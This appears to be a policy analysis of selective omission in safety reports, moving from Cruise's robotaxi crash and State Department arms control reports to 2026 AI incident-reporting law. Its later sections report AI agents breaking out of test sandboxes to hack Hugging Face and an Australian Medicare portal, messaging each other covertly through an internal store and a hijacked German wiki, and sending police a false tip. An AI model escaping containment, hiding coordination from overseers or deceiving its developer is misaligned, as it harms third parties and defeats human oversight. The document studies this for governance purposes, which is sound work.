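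Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise meant to mislead. It blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and thought it implausible that Cruise would hide a video from the DMV after sending it to NHTSA. That argument is reasonable, but the firm hadn't interviewed any regulators and couldn't determine from the engineer's computer which video the DMV had seen.

The investigation was also less independent than it sounded. Cruise announced the results as "third-party findings", but the firm's clients were Cruise and GM. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), writing for a Stanford law centre, observed that the firm described Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported nothing about GM's. The investigation's mandate also did not cover the safety of the cars. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, noted that the outside investigations excluded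 safety engineering recommendations from their scope.

Ten months after the law firm's report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California describes the offence as providing a false record to NHTSA "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. The admission doesn't strictly contradict the law firm's finding, since trying to influence an investigation isn't necessarily the same as trying to deceive it. Still, someone who had read only the firm's report would hardly have expected the admission.

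In its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), the California Public Utilities Commission took the position that a company can break the commission's rules by omitting essential facts, even if nobody meant to mislead.

### What Cruise paid

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the crash. It said that the car's behaviour was dangerous and that Cruise's omission had made it harder to judge the safety of the company's vehicles. The DMV could have suspended the permits for the dangerous behaviour alone, so we can't tell how much the omission contributed to the decision.

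Cruise responded the same day with a blog post claiming it had "proactively shared information" with all three regulators, including the full video. The CPUC called the claim misleading because Cruise had taken 15 days to give the agency a full account. Cruise first offered $75,000 to settle that case, then paid $112,500, which was the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days, according to Claims Journal (2024). The CPUC rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist (2024), a San Francisco news site.

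Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise paid $1.5 million for its incomplete crash reports. In November it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and federal prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years on condition that it cooperate, set up a safety compliance programme and report to them every year. The prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself and publishing the results.

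These three penalties for the omission total about $2.1 million. Cruise also paid $8 million, by SFist's account, to settle with the pedestrian it had injured. GM had spent nearly $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*. The penalties were about 0.02 per cent of that.

Cruise's larger losses are harder to attribute to the omission. After the suspension, it stopped driverless service in every city where it operated and recalled the software in 950 cars. The recall was a response to the software fault, which Cruise would have had to fix even if it had reported everything on the first day. Eleven employees who had been directly or indirectly involved in briefing regulators left the company, and in December 2023 it cut its workforce by 24 per cent.

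In December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* adds that the market had proved "full of reputational pitfalls" for GM. The omission may have contributed to the decision, but it would be wrong to attribute the end of the service to it alone.

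### The State Department's arms control reports

The US State Department must report to Congress by 15 April each year on arms control, including whether the United States and other countries are keeping their agreements. The public report may come with classified annexes, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group. In the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the chapter on American compliance comes first and takes up about four of 51 pages.

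The best-documented dispute concerns the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet medium-range land-based missiles. In June 2013, a news report claimed that a Russian missile test violated the treaty. The House Armed Services Committee had also adopted an amendment stating that Russia was in "active noncompliance" with its nuclear arms obligations. The State Department published its yearly report on 12 July and changed little of what it wrote about Russia. Thielmann concluded in *No Evidence of INF Treaty Violation in 2013 Compliance Report* that the State Department's report provided no obvious basis for the committee's charge.

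By June 2015 the State Department had determined that Russia was violating the treaty. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, then cited a later edition as evidence against the department in *Report Shows State Department Lied About Russia Arms Violation*. It argued that officials had confronted Moscow about the violation while keeping it from the public.

If officials already knew about the violation in July 2013, Thielmann had mistaken their silence for reassurance. But the accusation of selective omission is weaker here than in Cruise's case. The 2013 edition covered events only through 2012, so a violation that officials established in 2013 would have fallen outside its scope. The missile in the June news report may also have been different from the one the department later objected to.

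The department's account of its process suggests another innocent explanation. The U.S. Department of State (2024) says that it relies on evidence from the intelligence agencies and prepares the report with the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence. Officials may have needed time to agree on what the evidence proved, or they may have put it in a classified annex to protect its source. An annex would have informed Congress but not the public.

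Outsiders face the same difficulty when the department adds a charge. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation found several charges in the 2020 summary that were missing from the 2019 edition, along with stronger language about whether China, Iran and Russia were violating agreements or had done so in the past. Without the intelligence files, readers can't tell whether the department obtained new evidence or decided to publish what it already knew.

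The department paid no fine over the INF dispute, and it still publishes the report. Any cost it bore was to its reputation.

### Three effects on credibility

A discovered omission can make readers distrust the report itself or the author's other reports. The author may also find it harder to use a report against someone else. The two cases differ in how much evidence they provide for each effect.

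Distrust of a single report is the easiest kind to see and to repair. NHTSA refused to accept Cruise's first two reports as compliant, even though the agency had the video. Cruise could fix them by filing a third report that included the dragging, but critics of a State Department report can only hope for a better edition the next year. Dodge (2015) complained that the June 2015 edition discussed Russian violations only briefly and failed to account for others that were already known.

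Within days, the DMV began to distrust Cruise's other statements too. On 13 October, Cruise showed the DMV a new nine-minute video of the crash. One official thought the video skipped something, and the DMV insisted on having the 45-second version.

NHTSA's settlement with Cruise reflected doubt about the company's other reports, past and future. Cruise told NHTSA that it had reviewed every crash report it had filed under the same rules, and it added missing details to four of them. It also had to report every 90 days for two years on its operations, software updates, traffic violations and safety benchmarks.

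The four amended reports suggest that the regulator was right to look further. The details Cruise added concerned the role or performance of its own driving system, which is what a company would be most tempted to leave out. But all four crashes happened at low speed and caused no severe injury, and Cruise did the checking itself. The settlement also doesn't state how many reports Cruise reviewed, so we can't tell whether four is a large share.

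This effect is harder to find in the State Department's case because its harshest critics distrusted it before the INF dispute. *The Folly of the State Department's Assessment of U.S. Arms Control Compliance* (Spring and Dodge, 2012) had already called that year's edition "not an objective assessment". The Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report* pointed out that the 2005 edition was about three times as long as the 2012 one, and accused the government of a long history of tolerating Russian violations. Heritage, a conservative think tank, also objected to the Obama administration's arms control policy, and its distrust may have come from that disagreement as much as from anything missing in the reports.

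Cruise's case also shows how an omission can undermine a fair complaint about someone else. On the morning after the crash, the fire department announced that it had rescued a pedestrian from under an autonomous vehicle, without mentioning the Nissan. Cruise had good reason to correct this, and the police later found the Nissan's driver "most at fault". But Cruise's leaders focused so much on this point that they neglected the rest of the story. On 24 October, the chief executive asked the DMV's director whether he would really suspend a permit over a "human led accident". The DMV suspended it anyway. By then it was objecting to what the Cruise car had done after the Nissan hit the pedestrian, and to Cruise's silence about it.

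The State Department should care even more that discovered omissions make a report less useful against a third party, because its reports accuse foreign governments. A government that finds a relevant omission can talk about the omission instead of answering the charge. It could do the same with an American test report on a foreign AI model.

American critics have already found material for such replies. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* noted that an edition listing Iran's breaches of the 2015 nuclear deal did not mention efforts to restore the deal. Iran had begun those breaches a year after the United States withdrew. The Federation of American Scientists discussed the 2020 edition alongside a series of American retreats from arms control, including withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty. Leaving a treaty isn't a breach of it, so a compliance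 report might properly omit such decisions, but an accused government could still bring them up.

There is less evidence that accused governments actually reply by pointing to omissions. Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*, reports that a Chinese spokesman answered the 2020 edition by saying that China remained committed to the nuclear test ban treaty. He could have given the same answer to a complete report. Russia did accuse the United States in turn of breaking the INF Treaty, but according to the Washington Free Beacon the State Department included that accusation in its own report, so Russia could not point to it as an omission.

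### Omissions that nobody discovers

The cases collected here, including Cruise's, are all omissions that were discovered. Undiscovered omissions bring no penalty, so the average penalty across all omissions must be lower than the average in these cases. Nobody knows what proportion of omissions are discovered, but if it were one in ten and Cruise's $2.1 million in fines were typical, the average fine per omission would be $210,000.

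We also don't know what would have happened if Cruise had described the dragging to the DMV on 3 October. The department might have suspended the permits that same week, because the car would have been just as dangerous, or Cruise might have kept its permits while it fixed the software.

Cruise's omission was unusually easy to discover. The crash happened on a city street, and police and firefighters came to the scene. Cameras recorded the dragging, and several agencies shared information about the crash. Cruise itself sent the video to NHTSA within a day. An AI model that misbehaves on its developer's servers may leave no such evidence outside the company.

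## Which incidents the law requires developers to report

NHTSA could penalise Cruise because the agency's form asked for post-crash details that Cruise left out. AI developers have fewer such forms to fill in. A law that requires incident reports also sets a reporting threshold by defining which incidents count. A developer can legally stay silent about an event that falls below the threshold. That silence isn't selective omission as defined here, because the event is outside the scope of the required reports. But a legislator who hears that an agency has received no reports may wrongly conclude that nothing happened.

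The developer usually decides whether an event meets the reporting threshold, and may be the only party with the logs needed to decide. Some events go unreported because the definition of a reportable incident excludes them, and others because the developer interprets that definition narrowly.

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a good test case for the current definitions. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models broke out of their closed test environment and into Hugging Face's servers, where they looked for the answers to the test.

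### The definitions and their deadlines

In the United States, reporting duties come mainly from state law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group.

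Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. Losing control of a model, for instance, counts only if it injures someone. The required harm ranges from "bodily injury" to more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

The fourth category does not require harm. It covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" the developer has put in place. The deception is reportable only if it occurs "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

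Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, to report "serious incidents". They must report these to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Under the Act, an incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) summarises these as death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property.

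The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) called the Act's term "serious incident" abstract. The Commission published draft guidance on the term in September 2025, but A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that the draft concerns a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems.

Developers can also sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, signatories must report a serious incident's timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the root cause. They must then send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. By contrast, a report under the American state laws needs little more than the date and a brief summary, according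 to Arnold and Llerena.

No US federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, according to a Reuters explainer that CNA carried in September 2026. Listed companies must disclose any cybersecurity incident that they determine is material to investors. But a developer that sees something alarming in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if the event exposed no data and hurt no consumers or investors.

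The table lists the deadlines. Those for the state laws come from Fischer and Presta, and the five-day and fifteen-day limits in the Code come from The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

| Rule | Deadline | In force in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Yes |
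| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | No, it starts at the beginning of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | No, it starts at the beginning of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | Yes, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days by severity, including 5 days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Yes, for developers that signed it |
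| US securities rule for listed companies | Four business days after the company determines that the incident is material | Yes |

### The Hugging Face breach under American law

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force when the breach happened. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, so a developer's duties can start before it releases anything. OpenAI had released only one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that alone wouldn't exempt the breach.

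The incident falls outside three of the four categories because it does not meet their harm requirement. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* reports that the models reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and some of its service credentials. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below a billion dollars.

That leaves deception. Arnold and Llerena think the models may have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, since they got round its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the models may simply have used every available means to solve the task, without trying to hide what they were doing. A month later, OpenAI published a more detailed technical report. According to Metz and Stone's account of it in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, the models had also subverted restrictions that kept them from messaging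 other agents. This is good evidence that they subverted controls, but it doesn't settle whether they deceived anyone, because an agent can break a rule openly.

The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help the company. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack a target in a controlled environment, and Arnold and Llerena found no sign that it had designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company.

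They consider the last condition, "materially increased catastrophic risk", the hardest to meet. The breach showed that the models could carry out a long attack by themselves, but it caused little financial harm and no injuries, far short of mass casualties.

All three conditions have to hold. If each had a 60 per cent chance of being met, independently of the others, the chance that OpenAI had to report the breach would be 22 per cent. Arnold and Llerena conclude that it is unclear whether the state laws cover the breach. They also object that the definition requires a report only if the model deceived its developer, which officials need the report to find out.

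The doubt has remained since then. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no breakout had clearly met the definition. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach that month, and according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* he relied on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. He may have chosen those claims because he doubted that SB 53 applied, or for other reasons.

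Older data breach laws place most of their duties on the organisation whose systems were breached. All 50 US states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. The breached organisation has the same duties whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker* finds no clear answer on whether a developer must notify anyone when its AI breaches someone else's systems.

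The securities rule didn't apply, because neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face was a listed company in July. It also wouldn't cover many similar incidents at listed developers, because the larger a company is, the worse an incident has to be before its investors would care. For a company worth a trillion dollars, few intrusions into other people's servers would be serious enough.

American law may therefore not have required OpenAI to report the incident. The company said publicly on 21 July that its models had breached Hugging Face, five days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

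### The same breach under European law

The European definition depends on what an incident leads to, so harm to Hugging Face counts as much as harm to OpenAI would. It is less clear whether the harm was serious enough. Fischer and Presta doubt that the breach led to any of the four outcomes. The models did download source code, which might be called harm to property, but the Act requires serious harm. In non-binding guidance, the Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI would have a weaker argument against having to report the breach under the Code of Practice, which it signed in full, because the Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches would make little sense if they didn't have to be reported.

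Whether the Act covers a model under test is more disputed. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules for this reason. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers also think the exemption puts testing out of the AI Office's reach.

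DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. OpenAI could respond by pointing out that the unreleased model carried out most of the break-in. The company had also switched off safety filters that its commercial products normally use, so it could argue that the version of Sol in the test was not the one it sold.

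According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a Commission official told Euronews that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. This position doesn't depend on which model did what. The Act's text gives it some support, since the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant to confine its test to the laboratory, but the test reached another company's live servers.

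Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI was legally required to report the Hugging Face breach, but that developers may not have to report future incidents. If the next breakout involves only unreleased models, the argument based on GPT-5.6 Sol's release would not apply, and the duty to report may depend entirely on how the Commission interprets the exemption.

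### What OpenAI told Brussels

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the Commission learned of three incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Press accounts of what the company filed contradict each other, so the exact words of officials matter.

Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, and so does Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. In the earliest official statement, on 31 July, a Commission official claimed less, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their recent incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The official added that the companies would report more information and that the Commission might follow up "more formally".

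These words show that OpenAI told the Commission about the breach before it told the public, but not that it filed a formal report under Article 55. Constantin, relying on Euronews, also writes that both companies handed over their documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and demanded more. Until the Commission or OpenAI publishes something more specific, the safest description is that OpenAI gave the Commission private notice.

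In the second incident, OpenAI agents used a dormant German wiki as a message board that spring. On 7 September, the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report. CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* and The Next Web both understood him to mean a report on the wiki. But eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident.

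ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) has the fullest quotation. Regnier said that the Commission was fully aware of "the incident", then that it had received an incident report from OpenAI and was examining it. He didn't name the incident in the quoted words, but reporters were asking about the wiki, which OpenAI had confirmed two days earlier, so the report was probably about the wiki.

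If OpenAI did file a report, it may not have had to. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable harm. Before the filing became known, Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the Code sets no deadline for this kind of event. Regnier would not say when the report arrived. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI volunteered the information or sent it only after researchers had published their findings.

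The third incident involved RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claim about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company hadn't filed a formal report.

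Euractiv's headline accuses OpenAI of not following the reporting rules, but the evidence doesn't show that it broke them. OpenAI could lawfully leave out the incident whether its own account or the researchers' is right. By OpenAI's account, there was nothing serious to report. The researchers say the agents attempted an attack, but an attempt that led to none of the four outcomes would still fall below the reporting threshold.

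Because OpenAI had reported only its worst breach, Euractiv also suggests that the company reads "serious incident" narrowly. That theory would be weaker if OpenAI also reported the wiki incident, because it would then have reported one harmless event but not another.

### Whether to lower the threshold

The main argument for a wider definition is that near misses can warn of more serious incidents. OpenAI's models first reached the open internet by 26 May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and a team at the company noticed. OpenAI later wrote that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. The company probably had no legal duty to report the May escape, because the escape had harmed nobody.

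If developers must report only the escapes that cause harm, a regulator may not learn about many others. For example, if one escape in fifty causes reportable harm, the regulator will receive its first report, on average, at the fiftieth escape. If developers had to report every escape, the regulator would learn of the first one, while there was still time to ask for better containment.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents broadly enough to include these cases, as events that "did or could have caused harm". Arnold and Llerena would instead have developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or hacking capabilities, and failures of safety or security. They argue that a wider definition would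 add little work because the state laws ask for so little detail. Lawmakers could keep the narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures.

OpenAI itself has called for part of this. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training or evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The word "could" would cover failed attacks. But OpenAI asked for a duty to monitor, which doesn't necessarily include a duty to report. Its definition also covers only third parties' controls, so the May escape, in which the models got past OpenAI's own controls, would not have counted by itself.

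Members of Congress have also proposed federal rules. The FRONTIER Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, includes incident reporting and independent audits (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*).

The most practical objection is the number of incidents. California's attorney general cited "80 known incidents" when he sued OpenAI. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites an account that puts similar misbehaviour across the leading developers at tens of thousands of incidents. The two counts cover different companies and probably use different definitions, but the gap suggests that the number of reportable incidents depends heavily on where a legislature sets the threshold.

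If an agency received 20,000 reports a year and only 80 were serious, its staff would have to find one serious report in every 250, and a developer that wanted to hide a bad incident could file it among hundreds of trivial ones. This is a larger problem than the workload. At an hour per report, the agency would need about 11 full-time staff to read them all, which a government can afford.

A wider duty could also discourage developers from looking for problems. Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia's business school told Buie-Moltz that companies might hide vulnerabilities if they feared that a report would automatically bring punishment or a shutdown. They might also monitor their models less closely, since a developer can't report what it never noticed. The Commission has tried to reduce the fear of punishment by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's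 *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that this principle has not yet been shown to hold in practice.

The other concern is security. The models that attacked Hugging Face used previously unknown software flaws. A detailed report on such a flaw would help attackers if it leaked before anyone fixed the software. As with published test results, the danger is mostly in the details, which developers can send later or keep confidential. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers could first send a simple notice and supply the rest after dealing with the incident.

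They also recommend periodic reports, in which developers could combine and anonymise less urgent events. This would answer much of the objection about volume. A developer could report serious harm and escapes within days, and give quarterly totals for minor misbehaviour, along with the number of test runs. Officials could see whether minor misbehaviour was becoming more common without reading about each case. The developer would still decide which events were minor, so officials would need the power to inspect a sample of them.

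A lower reporting threshold would not help with incidents that the developer misses. OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the takeover of the German wiki, according to The Next Web, and outside researchers found it. The Code of Practice partly addresses this problem by requiring signatories to check media reports and research papers for incidents involving their models and to give outsiders a clear way to report them.

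## What AI developers disclosed, when, and who found out first

Most of the incidents that alarmed regulators in 2026 happened during developers' own training and testing, where outsiders could see little. To judge whether a developer left an incident out of its reports, a reader needs to know when it happened, when the developer learned of it, when the developer told the people affected or the authorities, and when the public found out. The date the developer learned of the incident matters most, because a developer can selectively omit only what it knows, but that date is also the hardest to find.

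| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told those affected or the authorities | When the public learned, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face breach | From 10 July | Late May for early signs, 20 July for the breach | 20–21 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July |
| OpenAI: German wiki | Spring | Weeks before 5 September | By 7 September (EU) | Early September, from outside researchers and Reuters |
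| OpenAI: RubyGems | May | Unclear | Unclear | September, from outside researchers |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September, from Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Second half of July | Before publication (EU) | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Anthropic: fourth hacking incident | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | September, from Anthropic |
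| Anthropic: false police tip | About August | Unclear | Unclear | 9 October, from Anthropic |
| Meta | Months before publication | Unclear | Unclear | By mid-September, from Meta |
| Google: Gemini's entry into three companies | Nearly two months before publication | Unclear | Unclear | By November, after the Wall Street Journal asked |

### Incidents the developers had not noticed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a timeline of the breach. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that the test environments could reach. Agents began using the store as a message board, and on 26 May one of them found a way through it to the internet. An internal team noticed message board activity and some forbidden internet access in late May.

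On 4 July, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it went down. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI then restarted its hacking tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board and a new route to the internet, and within days they had taken over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company, and broken into Hugging Face. A security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents on 19 July, 68 days after the first note.

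Hugging Face, the victim, found out first. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. By then, Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and announced it.

The early signs that the internal team saw in May are harder to judge because it isn't obvious whose knowledge counts as OpenAI's. According to OpenAI, the people who led the July response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI blamed weak escalation, which is plausible in a large company. It deserves some credit for publishing this unflattering fact itself on 26 August, though METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its own investigation the same day and might have revealed the fact anyway.

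OpenAI also missed the activity because it did not run its monitoring software, which reads a model's written reasoning and flags suspicious plans, on these evaluations. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. It still suggests that OpenAI could have fixed the reason it didn't know about the breach. In Dye's terms, OpenAI had lowered the probability that it would know any bad news by not running the software.

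Anthropic's first three cases also went unnoticed for months. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* reports that the company reviewed its own tests after the Hugging Face breach and found that Claude models had reached the open internet from badly configured test environments and entered real systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of these tests to April and the disclosure to 30 July. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

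If the Hugging Face breach prompted the review, Anthropic knew the results for at most two weeks before publishing them. It informed the European Commission before the public, and later published an assessment of the models' behaviour in these incidents, which Fischer and Presta call comprehensive. On this evidence, Anthropic did not selectively omit the three breaches. But it found them only because a competitor's accident prompted it to look, and readers could not tell from its public silence between April and July whether its tests were secure.

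Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident (*OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). If the incident happened before the July review, either the review missed it or Anthropic knew about it and withheld it. An incident after the review would have no bearing on the July disclosure.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model under test had sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Judging Anthropic's candour depends on how much of the delay came before detection, though this matters little to the police. A company that detects an incident after 58 days and reports it on the 60th has a monitoring problem, while one that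 detects it on the second day and waits has a disclosure problem.

The evidence on Meta is even thinner. In September, The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* named Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among companies that had reported incidents months after they happened. Such a delay is consistent with either kind of problem.

### The Medicare portal

In its review after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also found an intrusion into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the intrusion in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct who knew what.

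Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, it emailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tips from the public.

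Agency staff opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, and he made it public in late September.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the delay occurred because OpenAI wanted to establish more of what had happened before contacting anyone affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given a similar reason for the company's slow disclosures in general, writing that it was trying to balance transparency against the need to understand "petabytes of agent activity logs" and work with the organisations affected.

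This explanation has some merit, because when OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, it could report that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. An email in mid-August might have caused more alarm and contained less information. But the flaw in the portal stayed open while OpenAI investigated, and someone else could have used it. OpenAI could have reported the flaw in August and sent its findings about patient records later. Kwon conceded to the committee that it was "better to inform even with partial information".

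One Portuguese report on the hearing, Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, conflicts with OpenAI's email by listing credentials among the things the agent looked at. If the report is right, the email was mistaken or OpenAI's review was incomplete at the time. The other accounts of the breach don't mention credentials, so the reporter may have made an error.

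Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. This is the best evidence in the company's favour. A developer that hid everything it could would not have told the victim a damaging secret that nobody else was likely to uncover.

The delay between the email and the public announcement was only partly OpenAI's doing. Officials needed time to check and repair the flaw, and the tabled messages show government staff worrying that the company might announce the breach before they were ready.

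OpenAI apologised publicly on 29 September, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026), and again at the hearing a week later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that Kwon said the company would now notify affected parties immediately and was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025. Both apologies came after Albanese announced the breach, so they are weaker evidence of candour than the email.

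By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. According to Mother Jones, it had also disclosed on 25 September that its agents had interacted in unanticipated ways with American government sites, including two belonging to the Securities and Exchange Commission, though it did not consider any of this a breach. Outsiders can't check that description without knowing what the agents tried to do, and readers would want to know about a failed intrusion attempt even though it wouldn't be a breach.

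### Incidents that developers knew about and did not publish

OpenAI's silence about its agents' activity on a German wiki is the clearest case of a developer choosing not to disclose. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by the agents on DSEwiki, a site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. They reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history and published a report on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

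Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki and decided not to disclose it, and The Next Web reported that the company's leadership knew for weeks. OpenAI's monitoring had missed the takeover, so the company may have learned about the posts only after the spring, perhaps during its review after the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI said it had stayed silent about the wiki activity because it did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that when OpenAI confirmed the episode, it also wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents.

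The first reason explains why OpenAI's security team might not have published the episode, but a safety report covers more than security. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used a stranger's website to talk to each other for two months. Even if they stole nothing, this would interest anyone who wanted to know how well the company controls its agents.

In its 26 August post on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI wrote that it had discovered "rare cases" in which agents found unapproved ways to collaborate during training. It said this often began when one agent left a note in "some external system" that other agents later found. It illustrated such messages with an example it called hypothetical but "highly representative".

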